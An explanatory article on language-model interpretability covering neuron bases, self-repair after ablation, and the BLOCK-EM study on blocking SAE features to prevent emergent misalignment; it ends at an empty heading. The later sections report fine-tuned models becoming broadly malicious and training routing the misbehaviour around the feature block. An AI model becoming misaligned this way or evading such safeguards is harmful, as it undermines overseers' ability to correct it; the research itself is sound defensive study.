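Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in language models have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), by colleagues of Cammarata, gives technical evidence for this from a Qwen model that uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token. Keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected blocks and setting the rest to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

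That figure comes from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a complete explanation of one token in a large model could be very long.

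In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue that researchers had looked too much at what makes a neuron fire and too little at what it adds to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the word "John", as the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

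This measure does not rule out a neuron that contributes one concept on some inputs and an unrelated one on others. But it weakens the old argument from polysemantic neurons, much of which relied on lists of the inputs that activate a neuron. SAE labels rely on the same kind of list, so some SAE features may also look more or less coherent than their effects on the output are.

Using neurons instead of SAE features would avoid several of the problems described above. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector to the residual stream. The activation and the vector both come from the model itself, so neurons do not change with an SAE's training seed or split when a researcher chooses a larger dictionary. Switching a neuron off removes its entire contribution, with none left in an SAE's reconstruction error. Neurons are also closer to the weights, which could make it easier to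 trace how one part of a model activates another.

MLP neurons would not replace every use of SAEs. Attention layers write to the residual stream without using MLP neurons, and the stream has no natural set of coordinates. Because far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, their contributions must overlap even if each neuron has only one function. An SAE may still help find a concept that many neurons produce together.

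The practical results so far are mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. These neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

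Redundancy also appears when researchers study neurons without a dictionary, so the dictionary can't be its only cause. In the first of their two articles, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If a model still names Paris as the capital of France after a researcher switches off one of these neurons, the remaining signal comes from other parts of the model.

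## How later layers compensate when a component is removed

If a model still answers "Paris" after a researcher switches off a neuron, other parts of the model may have been supplying that answer all along, or they may have changed their output because the neuron was missing. Researchers call such a change self-repair. It happens within a single run, with the weights unchanged, unlike recovery during further training. Like redundancy, self-repair can make a component seem to matter little even if it does a lot in the intact model.

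Almost all the evidence on self-repair concerns MLP neurons and attention heads (the units that work in parallel within an attention layer), not SAE features. Later layers may well compensate for a removed feature too, because they read the same residual stream whether a researcher removes a feature or a head's output from it.

### Direct and total effects

The model normalises the final residual stream by dividing it by a number that grows with the stream's magnitude, then multiplies the result by a fixed matrix to get the logits. If we hold the divisor fixed, each token's logit is a sum of contributions from the components that wrote to the stream. A component's contribution is its direct effect. Its total effect is the change in the logit when a researcher replaces the component's output and lets every later component run on the altered stream.

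McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because an ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also break whatever later layers build on it. In most layers of the model they studied, they found the reverse. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use this discrepancy to measure compensation:

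self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and an ablation removes that contribution. If nothing else responds, the logit falls by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.8, self-repair is −0.3, which means later components did worse without the head. The measure is of little use for early layers because they influence the output mainly through later layers, so they have large total effects but almost no direct effect.

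A component with a large direct effect can have a total effect of zero for two different reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with two toy models. In both, an early component contributes 5 to the output, but ablating it leaves the output unchanged. In the first model, a later component cancels the early one by always contributing its exact opposite, so the output is always 0. In the second, the later component is a backup that contributes nothing while the early one is intact and 5 when it is missing, so the output is always 5.

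### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers found the first clear case of self-repair in 2022, while mapping the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence about two people. A few attention heads, called name movers, attend to the name that appears only once and raise its logit. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads, which they called backup name movers, restored much of the lost increase.

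Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The intact model's logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and removing the three main name mover heads changes this margin by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

One proposed explanation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages it to develop backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation. When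 they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

In the study that named the Hydra effect, much of the compensation came from late MLP layers lowering the favoured token's logit less, rather than from later layers adding new support. These MLP layers often lower the logit of the token the model favours most, but they lower it less when an attention layer supporting that token is missing. In the middle of the network, this change and the new support together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth, and after an ablation at layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

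### Normalisation and erasing neurons

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, whereas Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the data used to train the small model Pythia-1B. For each head, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation.

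Part of the repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Let S be the divisor used for normalisation in the intact model and S′ the divisor after the ablation. If no later component changes its output, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, which makes the divisor S′ smaller than S and enlarges every remaining contribution. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Rescaling the original logit adds 0.30, and removing the head's rescaled effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2 per cent change in the divisor therefore offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider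 this figure a rough indication.

Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the repair to individual MLP neurons that erase part of an earlier head's contribution. If a head contributes 1 and a later neuron responds with −0.7, removing the head lowers the total by only 0.3, because the neuron's −0.7 disappears too. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect by itself. But the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt, and many others made small changes that largely cancelled out. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

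### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for a removed component already oppose it in the intact model. They call these components counterweights. On their account, ablation reduces the signal that counterweights respond to, so their opposition weakens.

To test this, they reduced a component's signal gradually instead of deleting it. They asked four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer.

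A number λ, which they call the dose, sets how much of its normal signal the core carries. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 4, and half the difference is 2, so on the true statement

activation = 4 + 2λ

At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation of 6. At λ = 0 its activation is at the midpoint, which favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has the activation for the false statement.

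At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later directions contributed to the right answer. They did so by replacing a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement at the same dose and recording how far the preference for the right answer fell. (Most of the directions were single neurons, and the rest were parts of attention heads or combinations of neurons.) They found that the contribution E of each direction approximately follows a straight line:

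E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the direction contributes when the core favours neither answer, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to the core's signal. If γ is negative, the direction opposes that signal (a counterweight), and if γ is positive, it passes the signal on (a relay).

Take a core that contributes 4λ and a counterweight that contributes 0.5 − 1.5λ:

| Dose λ | Core | Counterweight | Output |
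|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving λ from 1 to 0 removes 4 units of the core's contribution but lowers the output by only 2.5, so self-repair is 1.5 by Rushing and Nanda's measure. The counterweight follows the same rule, with the same two coefficients, throughout. It looks like a backup that has switched on only because its contribution changes from opposing the answer to supporting it.

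A real switch that stays at −1 until the core's signal has almost gone, then jumps to 0.5, would give the same outputs as the counterweight in the intact model (3) and the damaged model (0.5). An ordinary ablation compares only these two cases, so it could not tell the two components apart. They differ at intermediate doses. At λ = 0.5, the output would be 1.75 with the counterweight and 1 with the switch.

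### How well the law fits

Before running the intervention, Ahmad and colleagues used the models' weights to choose later directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie". The core could influence 81 of them. Of these, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at these new doses, depending on the model.

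The four highlighted counterweights, one from each model, all have a negative "own" term. Unlike the counterweight in the worked example, they still oppose the right answer when the core favours neither answer. They begin to support it only when the core carries the signal for the wrong answer.

The weights alone partly predict the size of γ. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the vector that the core writes to the residual stream aligns with the weights each later direction uses to read it. Within each model, this alignment had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of γ. The measure ranks directions by how strongly they respond, but it doesn't give γ's value or sign, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicts a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the size of γ.

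They then tested GPT-2 Small on the name task, using two of the name movers as the core and swapping the two names to vary the dose. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where the intervention can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The original researchers had classed five of these seven as backups. The strongest response came from a head already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. Its γ was −0.89, seven times the size of the next largest.

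The account could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw. In resample ablation, λ depends on which prompt supplies the replacement. On a true-or-false task where the original statement is true, a replacement from another true statement leaves λ near 1 and changes little, while one from a false statement moves λ to about −1. The same counterweight would then appear to compensate strongly when the replacement comes from a false statement and hardly at all when it comes from a true one.

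### Where the counterweight account falls short

The evidence for the law comes mainly from one task with one-word answers, and from directions chosen because they promote or suppress words about truth. The 52 to 16 split between counterweights and relays may be quite different for other tasks or directions. The law also covers only doses between −1 and 1, the range between the core's normal activations on the two statements. Outside that range, the response levels off for most directions and a straight line no longer fits.

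The straight line is an approximation within the range. Ahmad and colleagues report that a simple curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses considerably better. Their results therefore support a gradual response rather than an abrupt switch, at least in the directions that fit, but they don't show that the response is linear.

Of the 13 directions without a reliable slope, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Three heads in GPT-2 Small did not follow the law. One receives much of the core's signal through the strong suppressing head, and its response was curved but became linear when the researchers also controlled the suppressing head's activity. The other two were backup heads that barely responded.

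These two heads might still be backups. The experiment replaced one name's signal with the other's, while the classic ablation removes the signal from all the main name movers. A head that takes over only when the name signal is missing might not respond to the replacement. Ahmad and colleagues say they cannot rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

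Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from known suppressing heads. They used the same name task in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, and switched off the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the right name. They divided the total repair exactly into three parts:

| Source of the repair | Logits restored |
|---|---|
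| Suppressing heads that suppress less | 0.32 |
| Net change in all other heads and MLP layers | 0.51 |
| Normalisation | 0.14 |
| Total | 0.97 |

In the intact model, the suppressing heads lower the right name's advantage by 0.41 logits. If they can only stop suppressing, they can restore at most 0.41, so they can't explain the whole repair. This is evidence against a simple account in which the repair comes from a few heads that stop suppressing. It is weaker evidence against the law in Ahmad and colleagues' paper, because the 0.51 could include many small counterweights outside the heads that Gupta and colleagues identified. Testing this would require measuring those components at intermediate doses.

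Gupta and colleagues also found that larger models repaired less. They compared six Pythia models after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits to the right answer. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. The suppressing heads were much weaker in the largest model, so there was less suppression to release. Size alone probably doesn't determine how much a model repairs, since McGrath and colleagues found about 70 per cent restoration in a 7-billion-parameter model, though they removed whole layers and tested factual recall.

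### Ablations that take a model outside its normal range

Researchers often ablate a component by setting its output to zero, treating zero as absence, even though the component may never output zero on real text. In the example with core activations of 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero gives 4 + 2λ = 0, so λ = −2. The neuron now favours the false answer twice as strongly as it does on a real false statement, rather than being neutral, and later components respond to this exaggerated signal.

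Replacing the activation with its average, 4 in this example, gives λ = 0 for a typical pair of statements, but λ can be far from 0 when the neuron's two activations are nearly equal. If they are 5.2 and 4.8, the midpoint is 5 and half the difference is 0.2, so an average of 4 corresponds to a dose of −5. In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues found that average ablation pushed one of the two name movers outside the normal range on 40 per cent of pairs, and the other on 8 per cent.

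Zero ablation also strongly affects normalisation. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that setting its output to zero shrank the divisor on every token they examined, while resample ablation did so on about 91 per cent. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer came after this head, so normalisation must have caused the rise. Rushing and Nanda point out that training never prepares a model for such states, and suggest that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of the ablation. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor.

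An unnatural edit can also exaggerate a component's importance, because any large enough disturbance may damage the output. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) used a size-matched random control to separate the effect of losing a component's content from the effect of the disturbance itself. MambaVision, the main model they tested, is an image classifier that combines attention layers with Mamba layers. They replaced one block's output with its average and recorded the resulting change. For the control, they shuffled the coordinates of that change and added it at the same place. A change of (3, 0, −1) might become (−1, 3, 0), which has the same length but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

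On 50,000 images, the real and shuffled changes reduced MambaVision's accuracy by almost the same amount. In the smallest model, the average difference between them was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, the real ablation reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the control can detect lost content when the loss matters. The two results are close in MambaVision partly because removing one block does little harm, lowering accuracy by about a third of a percentage point on average in the smallest model.

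That robustness disappeared when Kousar and Zia removed all the attention blocks or all the Mamba blocks together. This did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of removing each block alone. Shuffled changes to the same groups compounded far less. The blocks therefore carry important content as a group, which single ablations barely revealed.

Gong and colleagues used a different kind of control to check whether the backup heads in GPT-2 Small respond to the loss of the name movers or to damage in general. They removed the name movers and ranked the remaining heads by how much more the output then depended on them. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head about 94 per cent of the time. They then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that disturbed the output about as much as the name movers did when removed. When they removed these sets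 instead, the figure was about 40 per cent, slightly below chance. The backups' growing importance therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

### Removing SAE features

Experiments with matched controls have also shown that sets of SAE features can matter a great deal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-2B four tasks in which the prompt shows the model what to do, such as copying a sequence of random words or applying made-up rules. For each task, they selected the features that fired on at least 90 per cent of the examples at the last token before the answer. They ablated these features together, added the reconstruction error back and measured accuracy on questions the intact model had answered correctly. For comparison, they also ablated 20 random sets of features,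 each the same size as the selected set, that fired about as often and as strongly.

The results for a TopK SAE with about 65,000 features were:

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Average accuracy without random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Finding the label for a set of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a made-up rule | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
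| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Removing the selected features also did more damage than the average control for two other types of SAE, so the result held in all 12 combinations of task and SAE. Any compensation by later layers was not enough to restore normal performance. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the SAE. On the labelling task, removing 25 features from a ReLU SAE left accuracy at 76.5 per cent, although both SAEs decompose the same activity in the same model.

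Hoang and colleagues caution that these results don't show that every feature in a set is necessary. The results also don't show what the features contribute. Removing features that fire at the last token of nearly every example would lower accuracy whether they help perform the task or carry something more general, such as a cue that an answer is due.

Removing a single feature can have very little effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on a classifier that identifies aircraft in photographs. He or she picked eight features with recognisable themes, including landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most strongly. Removing a feature from the whole image never changed the classifier's answer. On average, it lowered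 the correct answer's logit by 0.098, while removing random features had almost no effect.

Blurring the part of the image around the feature's strongest activation lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22 per cent of the answers. Blurring a random area of the same size changed only 4.5 per cent. The features therefore fire on parts of the image that matter to the classifier, even though removing a single feature has little effect. Blurring removes everything in the area, including evidence that other features represent, so its larger effect doesn't show that later layers compensated for the missing feature.

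Such compensation is unlikely here because Sharma's SAE decomposes the network's last feature layer. After that layer, the classifier only averages over the image and computes its answer, so almost nothing remains that could compensate for a removed feature. The evidence for each aircraft is more probably spread over many features and places in the image, as Sharma suggests. Some features may also have little influence. Sharma did not test this by removing several features together, and eight hand-picked features may not represent the rest.

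### Telling irrelevance, redundancy and compensation apart

As well as irrelevance or redundancy, a small effect after one ablation can reflect compensation by a later component. Suppose a model gives a certain answer whenever a score is above 2. The score is the sum of contributions from component A and a later component B:

| Experiment | A is irrelevant | A and B are redundant | B compensates for A |
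|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 + 6 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| A removed | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| B removed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A removed, B held at its normal contribution | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Removing A leaves the answer unchanged in all three models. The score gives more information than the answer, but not enough to determine how much A contributes. In this case, A contributes 6 and B restores 5 when A is removed, so the score falls from 6 to 5. The same fall could also mean that A contributes only 1.

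Joint ablation helps when a researcher compares it with ablating A and B separately. If removing either component leaves the answer unchanged but removing both eliminates it, A cannot be irrelevant. This pattern doesn't distinguish redundancy from compensation, because both models in the table produce it. To tell them apart, a researcher can remove A while holding B at its normal contribution, so that B cannot respond to A's absence. After removing the name movers in GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues prevented the other heads they had identified from changing their output. This sharply reduced the model's preference for the right name, so those heads' response was helping to maintain it.

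These tests still do not distinguish a dormant backup from a counterweight. In the earlier example with a core of 4λ and a counterweight of 0.5 − 1.5λ, removing the core's signal lowers the output from 3 to 0.5, while removing the counterweight raises it from 3 to 4. The two separate effects add up to a loss of 1.5, but removing both gives a loss of 3, twice as much, even though no dormant component has switched on. Gong and colleagues' factor of 1.9 for the name task therefore shows that the heads interact, but not whether the backups were dormant beforehand. Measurements at intermediate doses are better suited to determining whether they were.

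A researcher also has to know which components to remove together. Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those measurements can distinguish the two. Their own method removes a known set of components, then ranks the remaining ones by how much their effects grow. This takes a few runs per candidate, whereas testing every pair in a dictionary of 65,000 features would require about two billion joint ablations. The ranking isn't perfect, and some heads near the top for GPT-2 Small were not known backups. Removing larger sets also disturbs the model more, so joint ablations need control sets of the same size.

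When a researcher ablates one SAE feature of a residual-stream vector, the other features at that token and layer keep their values, so they can't compensate for it. Ablating several of these features together can reveal redundancy, including redundancy from duplicate features in the dictionary. To detect compensation, the researcher has to observe or freeze components in later layers. Hoang and colleagues removed features at a single layer, and their accuracy figures measure only the total effect. Neither these results nor Sharma's show whether the Hydra effect also occurs between features, a question McGrath and colleagues raised in 2023.

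## How training restores a behaviour after its features are blocked

Self-repair leaves the model's weights unchanged. If researchers block a feature during training, the weights can change too, and over many updates gradient descent may restore the behaviour through features or directions that the block doesn't cover. Researchers can't predict this rerouting by ablating a feature in a finished model. If the behaviour disappears, the current weights depend on the feature, but further training could produce weights that don't.

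A small example shows how a block can seem to work and then fail. Suppose training rewards a model for bringing a quantity m up to 4, and m = a + 0.1b, where a is the activation of a blocked feature and b that of an unblocked one. The loss is

(m − 4)² + λa²

Without the penalty, gradient descent mostly raises a, because a has ten times as much effect on m as b does. With λ = 9, a soon settles near 0.4, and so does m, so the penalty seems to have removed 90 per cent of the behaviour. But nothing penalises b, and raising it still lowers the first term. As training continues, b climbs towards 40, a falls to zero and m returns to 4. The recovery takes more than 100 times as long as reaching 4 without the penalty, so a short experiment would miss it. A larger λ makes m lower at first but doesn't slow its return.

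### How BLOCK-EM chooses and penalises features

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by penalising the features that control it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that add to them. To find the features, they compared the original model with a copy already misaligned by fine-tuning on the same data. Their SAE had about 131,000 features and decomposed the output of layer 20 of 32.

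They chose the features in three stages:

1. They ran both models on the 44 general prompts that Wang and colleagues had used with GPT-4o. They kept the 250 features whose average activation was furthest above its level in the original model, and the 250 furthest below.
2. They steered with each of these 500 features at a fixed strength. A feature scored well if it made the original model misaligned and, steered the opposite way, made the misaligned copy behave better. They kept the best 40 or so from each list.
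3. For each remaining feature, they looked for the greatest strength that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent, and ranked the features by their effect at that strength. The top 20 became the blocked set.

Let z_k be the activation of feature k in the model being trained, and z_k⁰ its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same token. K⁺ contains the chosen features that had risen in the misaligned copy, and K⁻ those that had fallen. The penalty is

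L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ ReLU(z_k − z_k⁰)² for k in K⁺ + Σ ReLU(z_k⁰ − z_k)² for k in K⁻ ]

and training minimises

L_task + λ L_block

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the financial advice. The penalty is one-sided. If a K⁺ feature has an activation of 1 in the original model and rises to 3, it adds (3 − 1)² = 4. If it falls to 0.5, it adds nothing. The model is also free to change every feature outside the set of 20.

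### Results after one epoch

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the models on 29 general prompts that had not been used to choose the features. The original model gave no misaligned answers, and ordinary fine-tuning raised the misalignment rate to 40 per cent. With λ at 1,000, the rate was 21 per cent and almost no answers were incoherent. With λ at 100,000, the rate was 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent.

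Their count of incoherent answers includes satirical, absurd and off-topic ones. Some of that 12 per cent could be misbehaviour in another form, because Wang and colleagues had found sarcastic personas among the features that control misalignment. This is less of a concern in a second version of the experiment, which froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the layers up to the block. In that version, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent, and incoherence stayed close to what it was without the penalty.

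The same 20 features, chosen using only financial advice, also worked for other kinds of training data, such as bad health advice and vulnerable code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent across six domains. Incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points, and the models' success at the narrow task of giving bad advice or writing vulnerable code fell by 4.14 per cent. The method also worked on smaller models from the Llama and Qwen families.

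Penalising 20 random features did not reduce misalignment. Penalising the 20 features whose activation had changed most, without testing them by steering, reduced it only partly, which is further evidence that activation differences are a poor guide to causes. Misalignment dropped sharply when the blocked set grew from 10 to 13 features, but blocking only the three added features had little effect, so several features seem to produce the behaviour together.

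If training can't move these 20 features in the harmful direction, most of the misalignment does not appear over one epoch. This is stronger evidence than steering a finished model can provide, because it concerns how the misalignment forms.

### Misalignment returns

One epoch is a short run here, about 92 updates for 5,900 examples at 64 per update. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned after two epochs, compared with 21 per cent after one epoch with a penalty a third as strong. The comparison is rough, because the longer runs kept the learning rate constant instead of reducing it to zero.

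The penalty term stayed near zero throughout the longer training, so the task loss did not outweigh it. However, the penalty applies only to the answers in the training data, so it can't show whether the 20 features became active again on the general prompts used to measure misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Changed meaning.** Fine-tuning alters what the 20 features represent, so the penalty no longer blocks the same thing.
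- **Uncovered directions.** The layers up to layer 20 learn to send a similar signal through other features, or through activity that the SAE doesn't reconstruct.
- **A later workaround.** Layers 21 to 32, which the penalty doesn't affect directly, learn to produce misalignment from the restricted activity they receive.

The results suggest that training restores misalignment through directions the blocked features do not cover. There is good evidence against the alternative, that later layers work around the block. Misalignment still returned with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so changes in those layers are not necessary for it, though they might contribute when the layers are free to change.

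Activation patching supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the misaligned model's layer-20 vector at each generated token with the original model's vector for the same text. Misalignment fell to zero, no answers were incoherent, and only 2 per cent were refusals. The retrained later layers therefore do not produce misalignment from normal layer-20 activity. In a weaker test, the researchers patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, and patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones.

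Patching doesn't show whether the harmful signal uses directions the autoencoder doesn't cover or existing features whose meaning has changed. It replaces the entire layer-20 vector, which removes the signal in either case.

To look for new features that carried the misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their three-stage search on the model in which it had returned. They found a new set of 20 features and scored each by adding the misalignment it could induce in the original model to the misalignment it could remove from the misaligned one. The new set averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set. Layer 20 therefore still had directions that could control the behaviour, but more weakly. The model in which misalignment returned also had somewhat less misalignment to remove, which may account for part of the difference.

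It is less clear that training had moved the behaviour into these features. A search that tests hundreds of candidates and keeps the best 20 might find features with a moderate effect in any misaligned model. A useful control would be to search an ordinary misaligned model again, excluding the original 20 features. If the next-best features also had an average effect of about 14 points, they would have been contributing to the behaviour all along.

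Blocking a total of 100 features from the two searches kept misalignment consistently lower over several epochs. This would be expected if the signal had moved to the new features, but the larger set is also five times the size of the original. In their one-epoch experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the number of features blocked mattered much more than which search they came from. Blocking 100 features from the first search alone would have shown whether the new features had an effect beyond making the set larger.

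### Do features keep their meaning during fine-tuning?

The evidence that the features kept their meaning is the weakest of the three. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite earlier findings that SAE features usually keep working when a base model becomes a chat model. They also checked that their SAE still reconstructed layer-20 activations well throughout the longer training.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that a feature kept its function. Suppose two features fire equally often and equally strongly, and later layers use the first to produce malice and the second to produce formal language. If fine-tuning made those layers swap the two uses, the layer-20 vectors and the reconstruction error could stay exactly the same, but the penalty on the first feature would now block formal language instead of malice. Another reason not to rely on reconstruction is that Korznikov and colleagues found that even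 SAEs with partly random, frozen weights reconstruct a good deal of a model's activity.

The experiment with frozen layers is better evidence because layers 21 to 32 can't change to give a layer-20 direction a new use. This rules out the swap in this example. Changes in the earlier layers could still alter what makes a feature fire, or which other features fire with it. A direct test would use the original 20 features to steer the model in which misalignment returned, and check which texts now activate those features.

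Work on other models shows that the overall similarity of a model's activity can hide changes in its features. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and compared its activity before and after, using an SAE trained on the original model. These are the cosine similarities at layer 22, the deepest of the three layers tested:

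| Fine-tuning task | Raw activity | SAE feature activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The feature activations changed less in earlier layers. At layer 7, their lowest similarity was 0.874.

Features can fire differently even when the old and new vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.96. That similarity corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the new vector has a component at right angles to the old one equal to 28 per cent of its length. Chopra's SAEs also set a feature to zero when its reading is below a threshold, so a small change in the vector can switch a feature off. The results show that features fire differently after fine-tuning, but not that their meaning changed. A refusal feature with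 the same meaning should still fire more often in a model that has learned to refuse.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) suggests that the changes are concentrated in relatively few features. Across several models, only 7 to 27 per cent of SAE features changed their average activation after fine-tuning on good or bad examples, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. Most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection with alignment. But in every model, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play became stronger, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. If a researcher blocks only some of these features, training could plausibly still produce misbehaviour through the others.

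### The training task never stopped rewarding bad advice

In the BLOCK-EM experiments, the model was supposed to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious in general. Ustaomeroglu and Qu point out that this setup is harder than most safety tests because the two aims conflict. Every update rewarded incorrect advice, so changes along any unblocked direction that made such advice more likely still lowered the loss.

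The return of misalignment is less surprising given what Soligo and colleagues had found. In their work, a generally misaligned solution fit bad medical advice better than a narrow one did, and training returned to the general solution once a penalty on other subjects was lifted. BLOCK-EM never lifts its penalty, but the penalty covers only 20 features, so training can still reach the general solution in other ways. If the fine-tuning task were harmless and the data contained only a few bad examples, there would be much less pressure to get around the block. The same block might then last longer, but the BLOCK-EM experiments don't test this.

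One response is to stop training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tracked models from four families as they learned to write insecure code. In the runs that led to emergent misalignment, on average 93 per cent of the learning on the coding task happened before the misalignment appeared. Stopping at that point would keep most of the skill and leave little time for training to restore the misalignment without the blocked features. However, it requires regular tests for misalignment during training, and those tests can miss misbehaviour that their prompts don't bring out.

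Another response is to change what the examples teach. Inoculation prompting does this without requiring anyone to identify a feature. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, for instance by presenting insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. The training answers are then weaker evidence of malice. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that this reduced misalignment from 4.75 per cent to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba that they had fine-tuned on insecure code. The model also wrote less insecure code, so it had learned the narrow task less fully.

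### A suppressed feature can remain in the network

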